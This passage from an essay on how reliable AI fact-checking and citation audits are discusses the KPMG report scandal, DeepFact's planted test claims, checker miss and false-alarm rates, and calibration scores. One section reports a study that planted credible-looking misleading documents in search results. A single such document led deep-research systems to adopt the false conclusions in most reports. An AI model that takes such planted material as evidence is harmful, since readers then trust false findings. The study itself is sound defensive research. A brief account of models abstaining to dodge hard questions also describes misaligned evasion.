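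Errors of this size can change a headline figure substantially. If 80% of a system's citations are good, and the judge wrongly fails a fifth of those and wrongly passes a tenth of the bad ones, measured citation accuracy would be 66%. The direction of the error depends on the judge, and 50 or 100 checked cases are too few to estimate it well. A gap of 30 points between two systems under the same judge probably reflects a real difference, but a gap of five points may not. No single number from these audits can replace checking the particular audit that someone wants to rely on.

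### The KPMG report

Citation failures on this scale also occur in published work. In October 2025 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, published a report on how companies use "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks by itself, to serve customers. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026, after UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that it misdescribed their use of AI. The firm then began an investigation (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*).

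GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and false citations, uncovered the errors. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, its analysis, examined all 45 of the report's citations. Only five accurately identified a real source. Another 28 led to a real source but had a paraphrased title or other wrong details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool produced both the references and many of the case studies. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, and it calls some references hallucinations that others would call sloppy. But the *Financial Times* verified the errors, according to The Decoder, and the companies' denials don't depend on GPTZero's definitions.

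GPTZero also judged that 12 of the 33 traceable sources supported the claims, seven did in part, and 14 did not. Accurate references did no better than faulty ones. One of the five accurate references led to a source that fully supported the claim, as did 11 of the 28 faulty ones. Deleting only the claims with faulty references would have removed those 11 supported claims and kept two unsupported ones.

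The UBS case study is one of those two. Its citation named a real article about the bank's use of a Microsoft AI platform, so it passed the link and subject tests. It failed the support test because the article didn't describe agentic AI. A UBS spokesperson also called the report's claims "factually incorrect", International Accounting Bulletin reported. Another citation led to a Microsoft page about the Dutch telecoms company KPN that mentions "agents", meaning human staff, so a checker that matched keywords would have passed it. A third led to a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway that doesn't mention AI at all.

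Other large consulting firms have had similar trouble. Fortune (2025) reported that a Deloitte report for a Canadian province cited made-up papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses. Deloitte promised corrections and said they "do not impact the report findings". That may be true, but readers can't know until somebody finds real evidence for those analyses. By late July 2026, PwC, whose American firm employs Onweller and colleagues, faced a similar scandal, covered in TechSpot's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research*.

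Errors in a report can keep spreading after it is withdrawn. GPTZero found that trade publications, a major Czech newspaper and chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, had repeated claims from the KPMG report. If an audit checks one of those claims and cites KPMG, the link leads to a page on the right subject that supports the claim word for word.

### When every citation passes

An answer with sound citations can still mislead if it covers only one side of a debate. Of the 303 questions in DeepTRACE, 168 concern public debates, and some are leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted an answer as one-sided if it had no statements in favour or none against. In the deep-research modes, 55% of GPT-5's answers and 95% of Microsoft Copilot's were one-sided, though answers from one You.com product always covered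 both sides. When the researchers reversed the slant of a question, GPT-5's answer supported the opposite side.

The leading questions are partly responsible for the one-sided answers, and an answer with one token objection would pass as balanced. But an auditor can write a leading question without noticing. A prompt such as "Find evidence that this forecast is too aggressive" encourages the model to list accurate citations that all support the same conclusion.

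One bad page can do similar harm. A deep-research system finds a page that seems credible and directly answers its question, then condenses it into a note that may keep the conclusion but drop the details that would have raised doubts. Later steps work from the note, and by the time the system writes its report, the false conclusion looks established. The final citation accurately reflects its source, so none of the three tests will catch the error.

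*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) measured how often AI research systems adopt false conclusions from credible-looking documents. The researchers wrote such documents and inserted them offline into the search results of two open-source systems, each paired with three different models. The systems never reached the false conclusions without these documents, but a single document led them to do so in 54.7% of reports on average. Adding more documents had little further effect. Gemini Deep Research, which was given the documents as local files, adopted the false conclusion 27% of the time with one document and 54% with three.

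These rates are less vulnerable to judging errors than the citation scores. The judge only had to decide whether the report endorsed one particular conclusion, and it matched human reviewers on 99.7% of 300 reports. The rates don't show how often researchers meet such a page in practice, because the experiment always included one.

The models could spot misleading documents. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search all judged it misleading when they examined it on its own. Three of those five were the models inside the research systems, and they still accepted the same material in the middle of a long task. An important claim therefore deserves a separate check in a fresh session, without the notes it came from.

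Zhu and colleagues tried something close to that. After a system finished its report, another agent with web access checked and corrected it claim by claim, much as an evidence audit would. Depending on the model, between 60% and 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion without any defence, and between 20% and 58% still did after the check. Also telling the system to verify evidence during its original research lowered the rate further for two of the three models, but the third ended at 62%, slightly worse than with either measure alone. The checker searched the same pool of documents as the original system, so it could find the misleading page again and treat it as confirmation. An audit that searches the same web as the report it checks runs the same risk.

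## How accurate the verdicts are

An audit can cite a real page on the right subject and still return the wrong verdict. The model may misread the page, miss a better source, or apply too strict a standard of proof. To measure how often this happens, researchers need claims whose correct verdicts they already know, and such claims are hard to obtain for research reports.

### How fact-checking benchmarks work

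A fact-checking benchmark is a set of claims that people have labeled. The checker labels the same claims, and its score is the share of its labels that match the human ones. How well that score measures the checker's accuracy depends on where the claims came from and how accurate the human labels are.

For FEVER, released in 2018, Thorne and colleagues had annotators create claims by rewriting sentences from Wikipedia, sometimes changing their meaning. A checker had to find the passage that settled each claim, which was always in Wikipedia and usually only a sentence or two long.

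AVeriTeC, a dataset from 2023, contains 4,568 claims that people made in public, drawn from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026) points out that its annotators' agreement on verdicts reached only κ = 0.619, despite several rounds of review. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. If AVeriTeC's four labels were equally likely by chance, 0.619 would mean that two annotators agreed on about 71% of claims. On that assumption, a checker that matched one annotator on 75% of claims would look mediocre but would do better than a second human. AVeriTeC has also been public for years, so a current model may have been trained on some of the answers.

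SAFE, a checker published by Wei and colleagues in 2024, breaks a chatbot's answer into individual facts, runs a series of Google searches on each, and judges whether the snippets in the search results support it. This works for a claim about the year a company was founded, because a snippet can contain the whole answer.

A single snippet is seldom enough to check a sentence in a research report. Huang and colleagues found that the evidence is often scattered through a long document, and checking it can mean comparing several papers. If a report says that a teaching method works better in poorer schools, the checker has to find the relevant studies and see whether they compared the right groups of pupils. A snippet on the same topic will look like support even if the studies didn't make that comparison.

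A checker's small errors also add up when a sentence contains several facts. Suppose a checker wrongly fails 10% of true atomic facts, and fails a sentence if any fact in it fails. It will fail 10% of true sentences that contain one fact. If its errors are independent, it will fail 57% of true sentences that contain eight, since $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$. The same checker can therefore score well on short claims and very badly on dense prose.

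Accuracy also depends heavily on the evidence the model is given. Models that relied only on built-in knowledge scored 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. (Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all the labels, so a model can't do well by getting only the common ones right.) Reasoning added just 0.06, and high-quality, curated evidence helped most. Today's models probably know more, but an audit of a new forecast covers events that no model could have memorised.

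### DeepFact's labels and planted claims

DeepFact, which Huang and colleagues published in March 2026, is the most relevant test of verdicts so far because its claims come from deep-research reports. It gives each sentence one of three labels:

- supported, if sources back every factual part of the sentence, directly or by valid inference, and no equally credible source contradicts any part
- contradictory, if a reliable source refutes any part and nothing equally strong supports that part
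- inconclusive, if no part is contradictory but at least one part lacks clear support

Huang's team merge the last two labels into "unsupported" when they score a checker, so their accuracy figures don't show whether the checker can tell a false claim from one it found no evidence for.

The hard part of measuring accuracy was establishing the correct verdicts. The team needed some claims whose verdicts they knew without relying on anyone's judgement of the literature, so they wrote their own, called planted test claims, and hid them among the real ones.

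Most of the planted claims were sentences from the reports that the team had altered to make them wrong. This takes little work, because the person altering a sentence only has to confirm that the change introduced an error. The alterations copied mistakes that the team had seen deep-research systems make. Some attached a claim to the wrong source or an invented one. Others reversed cause and effect, merged two facts into a misleading one, dropped a qualifier, or stretched a finding to a field it didn't cover. The rest of the planted claims were sound. For these, the team picked narrow statements with a citation, such as a single statistic, and checked that the source supported them.

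The test set has 621 claims, of which 143 are planted. The team altered 120 of these to be wrong, and the other 23 are sound. When the experts in the study later saw how the team had made the planted claims, they agreed with all but one of the 143 intended verdicts (99.3%).

### What the experts' scores mean

The experts were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each wrote six research questions in areas where they had published as first author. Deep-research systems from OpenAI and Google and an open system running on Qwen-32B wrote reports on these questions. Each expert then chose one report per system, picking those they felt most confident about. They knew that the work included hidden tests and that they had to pass them to be paid in full. The test set has 15 reports, three per expert, so there seem to have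 been only five experts.

The experts first worked alone, reporting high confidence and getting 60.8% of the planted claims right. In each of three more rounds, an AI checker labelled the same claims. When the checker disagreed with the current verdict, the expert compared the two rationales and kept the stronger one. The experts didn't know how good each checker was.

| Round | Checker whose objections the experts judged | Claims needing expert work | Accuracy on planted claims |
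|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 621 | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are unreliable when they label claims alone and much more reliable when they judge disputes, but the numbers support a weaker version of this conclusion.

Since 84% of the planted claims were wrong by design, a person who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%. That is more than the experts scored in rounds 0 and 1 and only seven points below their final score. The experts didn't know what share of the planted claims were wrong, and most of the other claims they saw were sound, so their lower early scores don't show that they were worse than useless. But with so many planted claims wrong, 60.8% mainly measures how many planted errors the experts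 caught, and is a poor guide to how often they would be right about an ordinary report.

A hypothetical expert who catches 55% of errors and passes 90% of sound claims would score 61% on the planted claims. In a report where 27% of claims are unsupported, the rate that Huang's team found in theirs, the same expert would be right about 81% of the time. The score rises only because a smaller share of the claims are errors.

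The experts still missed a worrying share of the planted errors, even though they had picked their own topics and knew about the hidden tests. They judged 87 of the 143 planted claims correctly. If those 87 included all 23 sound claims, the experts missed 47% of the errors. If they got every sound claim wrong, which is unlikely, they missed 28%.

The later rounds are harder to interpret because the experts were returning to claims they had already studied, and each new checker was also stronger than the last. No comparison group reviewed the claims again without an AI checker's help, so the 30-point rise can't all be credited to the switch from labelling to judging.

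The detailed results for round 1 show that the experts weren't simply deferring to the checker. On the planted claims, the experts alone were right 61% of the time and the checker 73%, but the experts reached 80% after judging the checker's objections. They accepted its correction in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 19 of the 23 cases where they were right and it was wrong.

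In the remaining 16 errors, both the expert and the checker were wrong at the start, and the experts corrected none of them. Reviewing only disputes misses errors like these because the expert and the checker agree on the wrong answer.

The team also replaced the experts with AI agents. In every pairing, an agent that judged another's verdicts was more accurate than the other agent had been alone. It made little difference whether the stronger agent judged the weaker or the reverse. Huang's team take this to mean that the available evidence limits accuracy more than skill in weighing it does. If so, adding a second model to an audit will help most when that model runs its own searches.

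### The verifier and its rivals

DeepFact-Eval, the team's checker, searches the open web and then goes back to each document for details missing from that document's summary. For each sentence, it writes up to five queries at a time, keeps at most 40 sources, has a cheaper model summarise them, and can repeat the search once.

With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval reached 83.4% accuracy on the test set, 27.5 points more than SAFE with the same model. But SAFE is a weak baseline on this test. It scored 55.9%, while a program that marked every claim "supported" would have scored about 60%, because about 60% of the claims were sound. Three other checkers of the same generation scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. DeepFact-Eval also beat GPT-Researcher, an open-source deep-research agent that the team adapted for checking, by 14.3 points, which is a more informative comparison.

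Accuracy also hides which kind of error a checker makes. Huang and colleagues report the share of sound claims that each checker passed, $r$, and the share of passed claims that were sound, $p$. The false alarm rate is then $1 - r$. If $s$ is the share of sound claims in the test set, the miss rate is

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{r(1-p)}{p}.$$

With $s$ at 60%, this gives the estimates in the last column.

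| Checker | Accuracy | Sound claims wrongly flagged | Unsupported claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 59% | about 19% |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 1% | about 74% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 12% | about 22% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | about 19% |

SAFE missed no more unsupported claims than DeepFact-Eval. It was less accurate because it also flagged more than half of the supported claims, often when its search had found nothing. GPT-Researcher passed nearly every claim because it counted text on roughly the right topic as support. An author who ran it on a draft would see very few claims flagged and might wrongly conclude that the draft was well supported.

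A bigger search budget didn't help GPT-Researcher, whose accuracy fell to 68.3%. Checking ten related claims at a time, which is cheaper, lowered DeepFact-Eval's accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%. DeepFact-Eval scored 72.5% when running on the small open model Qwen-3-32B, still ahead of GPT-Researcher with the stronger GPT-4.1, so the procedure evidently matters as well as the model. All these models date from 2025, and those of late 2026 would probably do better, though moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 removed only a few of the misses.

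DeepFact-Eval's scores may be slightly too high because it helped shape the answer key. The key is the set of verdicts left after round 3, and DeepFact-Eval supplied the objections in rounds 2 and 3. Experts had to accept its objections before a verdict changed, but SAFE and GPT-Researcher had no opportunity to supply any. On claims that could reasonably be judged either way, the key probably leans towards DeepFact-Eval's reading. The team recognise that repeated updates could fit the benchmark to one checker's habits, and they plan a fresh expert review whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

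Results on other people's benchmarks avoid this problem. DeepFact-Eval matched the answer key on 84.6% of 188 claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and on 82.0% of those from Factcheck-Bench, which covers chatbot answers. After re-examining the mismatches, the team raised these estimates to 94.7% and 93.0%, because the key often seemed to be wrong. But reviewing only the mismatches can only raise the score, because any claim that the checker and the key both got wrong still counts as correct. On ExpertQA, where specialists had rated chatbot answers to their own questions, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of 200 ratings, even though the team had kept only sentences rated definitely correct or definitely incorrect. Experts who reviewed the disagreements often agreed with the checker, but the dataset gives no reasons for its ratings, so it is hard to say who was right.

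### What a flag is worth

Error rates like these become useful once a reader turns them into counts for one document. The checker from the earlier base-rate example catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If it audits an essay with 200 claims, 20 of them false, the author receives 34 flags. Only 16 are correct, so a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The other 166 claims pass, including four false ones.

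Any given claim had a 10% chance of being false before the audit. A flag still raises that to 47%, and a pass lowers it to 2.4%. Closely reading the 34 flagged claims is also far less work than reading all 200. But nobody is likely to reread the 166 that passed, and the essay's main argument may depend on one of the four false claims among them.

This checker judges 178 of 200 claims correctly, or 89%. A program that passed every claim would get 180 right, or 90%. When few claims are faulty, a checker can be less accurate than a program that does no checking, which is a good reason to ask for the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately.

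Here is the same essay with the rates estimated from DeepFact, on the assumption that they carry over and that "unsupported" means "false":

| Checker | Flags | Correct flags | False claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the example above | 34 | 16 (47%) | 4 |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 31 | 16 (52%) | 4 |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 7 | 5 (71%) | 15 |
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 123 | 16 (13%) | 4 |

GPT-Researcher's flags are the most trustworthy in the table, and it is the worst choice for anyone who needs to find the errors.

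QURI considers RoastMyPost good enough to flag issues for human review but not to be treated as an authority in public. Users have reported false alarms. One said that it marked a post's main thesis as false and cited as proof most of the arguments the post was written to rebut. Another clicked through a series of flags and found almost none that called for an edit. The developer investigated that second case and agreed that some checks were wrong. One check had apparently confused the number of animals killed with the number alive at any one time. Another had stopped after a short search that found only official denials, when a few more searches might have settled the question.

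The developer also noted that the fact checker had confirmed most of the claims it examined in that post. This is compatible with the user's complaint if the post had few errors.

### Disagreement that the labels create

Another way to test verdicts is to give several models the same claims and see whether they agree. The best-known recent attempt, by Lenz, mostly shows how much the choice of labels matters. Lenz sells fact-checking, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary chatbots do it badly.

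In May 2026, Jordanov gave 1,000 claims from Lenz's users to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro both with and without search. All five gave the same verdict on only 33% of the claims. On 21%, at least one answered "True" and another "False". These conflicts are weak evidence of disputes over basic facts, because the prompt offered "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" and "False" without defining them, included no "unknown" option, and forbade any explanation. Three of the five also couldn't search the web.

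Programmers on the forum Hacker News spotted the problems when kostaj (2026) posted the study there as *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*. One pointed to the claim that all almonds grow in California, which four models labeled "False" and Claude Opus 4.7 labeled "Misleading". All five may well have had the information that almonds grow elsewhere too. Many misleading statements are true, so "Misleading" has no fixed place on a scale from true to false, and its placement was left to each model. Claude Opus 4.7 used the two middle labels for 45% of the claims and Gemini 3 Pro for 6%. A majority of the models chose "Mostly True" on 76 claims, but they weren't unanimous on any of them.

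A separate problem was that models had no "unknown" option, so they had to guess when they couldn't know the answer. Another claim was that Ukraine had carried out a drone attack on Moscow on 18 May 2026. A model trained before that date and without search could not tell whether this was true, and the models split between "True" and "False". In an audit, readers would not be able to tell such a guess from a finding.

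Lenz had tried an "Abstain" option. kostaj, who posted for Lenz, said that some models used it heavily, apparently to avoid hard questions, and that the team dropped it so that models had to give a verdict. That decision has some merit, because a model that abstains whenever a claim is difficult isn't much use, and models that abstain at different rates are hard to compare. But for someone who has to act on the verdicts, "unknown" is more useful than a guess.

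Lenz's revised study, *Beyond Benchmarks*, used data from July 2026 and fixed several of these faults. It let every model search, asked for the reasoning before the verdict, and used five briefly defined labels from "True" to "False", though it still had no "unknown" option. At least one model dissented on 63% of claims, about as many as before, but one model answered "True" and another "False" on only 3%, down from 21%. We would expect such a drop if many of the earlier contradictions were forced guesses. It doesn't prove that they were, because the models and claims also changed, and Lenz warns against comparing the two versions' numbers.

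Neither study had a set of known correct verdicts to compare against, so neither gives an error rate. When two models contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but five models that agree can all be wrong if they used the same unreliable page.

### Verdicts that change or go out of date

The same model can also give different verdicts on the same claim if it is run more than once. Jordanov's study ran each model once per claim, so it can't separate differences between models from random variation within one model. The closest it came to a repeat was running Gemini 3 Pro with and without search, and the two verdicts matched on 75% of claims.

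The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots' consistency for its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, ranging from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance. *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, an article on the Turkish broadcaster's news site TRT Haber, seems to describe the same report and lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

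Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. Clear failures of consistency were rare, though one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Subtler faults were more common. Chatbots presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. The chatbots were also inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

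Ten weeks of daily questions produced roughly 1,500 answers per chatbot, which is plenty for studying consistency. But there were only 22 different questions, and an official website could settle most of them, so the good results may not extend to claims about chip supply or AI research.

The faults seem likely to carry over. Writing about AI goes out of date faster than writing about voter ID rules, and a checker with old information will mark a correct, current claim as wrong. One of RoastMyPost's acknowledged false alarms was a denial that recent AI models existed. Two of its evaluators, the fallacy checker and a general reviewer, don't search the web at all, so they can't look up newer information to correct what they learned in training. A checker makes an error similar to the one about the four nations when it applies a result for one version of a model to other versions, or a rule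 in one country to other countries.

Search doesn't always solve the problem. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models gave false information about fake images and false claims circulating online, both before and after it published its fact checks. OpenAI and Google objected that tests through the developer interface don't represent what their users see. That is a fair defence of the consumer products, but automated audits will often use the developer interface too.

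A test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, published two days later, had more encouraging results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The two tests' results may differ because state propaganda tends to attract published rebuttals, which a chatbot can find and repeat, while a new fake has none for the first few days. Most claims in a strategy essay never get a published rebuttal, so a checker has to work out the verdict from the underlying evidence.

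## What the confidence figures mean

Miss rates and false alarm rates describe a checker's verdicts in bulk. A confidence figure should do something more useful, which is to tell the reader how far to trust one particular verdict. But without a definition, "85%" can reasonably mean any of these:

- The claim is 85% likely to be true.
- The verdict is 85% likely to be the right label.
- The evidence scores 85 on some scale from worthless to conclusive.

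For a "supported" verdict, the probability that the verdict is right is often close to the probability that the claim is true. But if a "contradicted" verdict is 85% likely to be right, the claim has only a 15% chance of being true. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) converts confidence in the verdict into a probability that the claim is true when scoring a checker. A claim "confirmed" with confidence $p$ gets probability $p$, a "refuted" claim gets $1-p$, and an "uncertain" one gets 50%, whatever figure the model stated. The 50% is only a convention, since in an essay where nine claims in ten are true, a claim the checker couldn't settle is probably still more likely to be true than false. Labels like "partial" can't be converted this way.

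Strength of evidence is also separate from the confidence figure. The evidence about a fair coin is excellent, but the probability of heads is still 50%. In an audit, one claim might get 85% because a company filing gives the number in the claim but the checker could have misread it. Another might get 85% because five news stories repeat the same press release. A single new document could overturn the second claim, but probably not the first.

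In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked small research agents for two confidence figures, one for the evidence after the last search and one for the answer after giving it. The evidence figure had the lower calibration error in all four models they compared. The answer figure also depended heavily on the evidence figure. When the researchers altered the model's internal state at the point where it rated the evidence, its confidence in the answer moved about five times as much as when they altered the state at the end of the answer. Asking a model for its confidence again at the end may therefore add little.

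A low confidence figure is ambiguous too. A figure of 60% could mean that the evidence is thin, in which case the checker should search more, or that the claim is vague, in which case only its author can clarify it. An audit could rate the two separately. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested a similar split by having agents rate their confidence in an action separately from how unclear the user's request was. In one simulated household environment, this raised the agents' F1 score for knowing when to ask for clarification by 73%, averaged over five models.

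### Two ways to score confidence

A checker is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it states at 80% are correct. The usual measure of how far it falls short is expected calibration error. This sorts the verdicts into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share that were right in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

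$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_b-\text{average confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. The Brier score skips the grouping. It takes each verdict's confidence $p_i$, compares it with $y_i$, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, and averages the squared differences:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

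Lower is better for both. Suppose a checker gives 50 verdicts with 90% confidence, of which 35 are right, and 50 with 60% confidence, of which 30 are right.

| Stated confidence | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 35 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 = 12.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 12.0 |

The calibration error is half of 0.20, or 0.10, and the Brier score is 24.5 / 100 = 0.245. That Brier score is only slightly better than the 0.25 a checker would get by assigning every claim a 50% probability, although a calibration error of 0.10 sounds respectable.

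Now suppose the checker had stated 65% for all 100 verdicts, 65 of which were right. Its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score about 0.228, both better than before, although the figures would no longer distinguish between verdicts. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) warns that a model can score well on both measures by always stating its average accuracy. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that an audit's confidence column helps readers judge which verdicts are more likely to be right.

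### A useful ranking can be a bad probability

The opposite case is common and much more useful. Suppose an audit gives 50 verdicts at 99% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 at 90%, of which 20 are right. The figures are very badly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.345, but a reader who rechecks only the 90% group will find 30 of the 40 mistakes.

Researchers measure ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The imaginary checker scores 0.71.

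*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for 100 claims from machine-written biographies. Average confidence was 92% for the 83 supported claims and 83% for the five contradicted ones. AUROC was 0.88, so sorting by confidence would have put most of the false claims near the bottom. But anyone who read "83%" as a probability would have accepted the five false claims. Five is too few for a precise estimate, but audits could plausibly show the same pattern because stated confidence tends to fall in a narrow range near the top of the scale.

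How accurate a model's confidence figures are also depends on the material. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave recent models a folder of synthetic financial documents and 41 questions, each asked three times. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. On a quiz about reading values from charts, it also stated 98% but was right 97% of the time. A reader who had checked its calibration only on charts would have trusted it far too much on the documents. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident on the charts, stating 89% and getting 97% right, and was better calibrated on the documents. Sánchez found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how strictly the software marked answers, so small differences between models mean little.

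Better models don't always give better-calibrated confidence figures. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 private questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. More reasoning effort and larger models generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models had lower Brier scores than the human tester, though there was only one.

### Search and confidence in "Look It Up"

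Audits get most of their evidence from web search, so it matters whether searching makes a model's confidence more or less reliable. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested this with a benchmark first run in November 2025 and rerun with four models from 15 to 20 August 2026.

The benchmark has 783 questions about fixed facts, such as the last year before October 2008 in which the Dodgers played the Yankees in the World Series. Each model answers every question once without search and once with search available, and states a confidence between 0 and 1. Another 288 questions are about things that changed after the models' training, such as who South Sudan's finance minister is. Kale kept only questions whose answers appear near the top of an ordinary Google search.

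Search helped a great deal. In November 2025, with at most two searches per question, the small models did as follows:

| Model | Fixed facts, no search | Fixed facts, search available | Recent events, search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% |

In the August 2026 tests, the larger GPT-5 scored 90.7% on fixed facts with search. The scores on recent events are more worrying for an auditor because the answers were easy to find. GPT-5-mini didn't search at all on 36 of the 288 recent-event questions and Haiku didn't on 26, and both models got all of their unsearched questions wrong. Accuracy was also lower on questions where the models searched a second time, most likely because they were retrying questions they were already failing.

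Kale sorts the failures by where the search went wrong. In some cases the query left out a key detail, and in others the query was fine but the source was bad. For example, one model used a 1975 *New York Times* article to answer a question about Mozambique's president in 1996. In other cases the model found the right page but misread it. When asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, one model answered Tokyo and cited a list of host cities that includes Paris in 2024. A misreading like this would pass the link test and the subject test in any audit.

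In August 2026, calibration error on the fixed facts rose with search for all four models, from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kale concludes that search makes models overconfident.

### Scores that don't fit together

That conclusion doesn't fit the Brier score of 0.29 that Kale reports. GPT-5 got 90.7% of the questions right. If it had answered every question with 100% confidence, each right answer would have scored 0 and each wrong one 1, for an average of 0.093. Overconfidence couldn't have made the score any worse than that, because confidence can't go above 100%.

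If a model is overconfident in every group, its calibration error can't exceed its overall error rate either, because the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group can't exceed the proportion of answers in that group that are wrong. GPT-5's calibration error of 0.17 is nearly twice its error rate, and the other three models' calibration errors are also higher than their error rates. If the accuracy figures are right, much of the calibration error must come from underconfidence, meaning correct answers given with low confidence.

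Underconfidence doesn't reconcile the figures either. A Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, plus a remainder that can't exceed accuracy times the error rate, here 0.907 × 0.093, or about 0.084. For GPT-5 to score 0.29, its squared gaps would have to average at least 0.206. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the unsquared gaps would also have to average at least 0.206. That average is the calibration error, which Kale gives as only 0.17. Sorting answers into ten groups can lower the measured calibration error by a few hundredths, but only in contrived cases. The accuracy, calibration error and Brier score therefore almost certainly don't describe the same answers marked in the same way.

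Kale's confidence figures come only from the fixed-fact questions, so the harder recent-events questions can't explain the mismatch. The August prompt used the same wording for every model, "your confidence in the answer", with or without search. The November 2025 prompts referred to confidence in the model's own factual knowledge without search, but to confidence in the answer with search, so part of that earlier change may come from the wording. Kale tried a second wording on 100 questions, and the two sets of figures correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. This is mildly reassuring, but the correlation would be the same if one wording had raised every figure by 20 points.

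Marking errors are the more likely cause. The software compared each answer with a list of accepted variants, and nobody corrected its decisions by hand. In the study of self-reported confidence, this kind of marking rejected "Hazell" because the key listed "James Hazell", and one entry in the key was wrong. Fixing such cases raised measured accuracy by three or four points and made the models look noticeably better calibrated, because a correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence.

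Kale's counts also seem to differ from table to table. The breakdown of how search changed GPT-5's answers allows an accuracy of at most about 83%, not 90.7%. Similarly, in the 2025 figures, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 505 of the 681 questions it searched for, so even a perfect score on the other 102 would bring its accuracy to only 77.5%, but the reported figure is 84.6%. GPT-5's published Brier score and calibration error would be unremarkable for a model that was right about 60% of the time. If it had stated 63% confidence for half its answers and 91% for the other half, and got 60% of each half right, its Brier score would be 0.29 and its calibration error 0.17. This is a guess at what happened, and only the question-by-question results could confirm it.

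These discrepancies are too small to cancel out the accuracy gains from search. The finding about overconfidence may also be true, but it needs better support than these scores.

### Search compared with running code

Some of that support comes from *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, January 2026). It avoids the worst effects of the marking problem by looking only at average confidence in wrong answers. It compares Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct working from memory, the same model told to use a tool, and a version trained to use the tool, on only the questions that all three got wrong. The model has 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

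| Tool | Benchmark | From memory | Told to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Web search | HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Running code | AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Running code | AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Running code | MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

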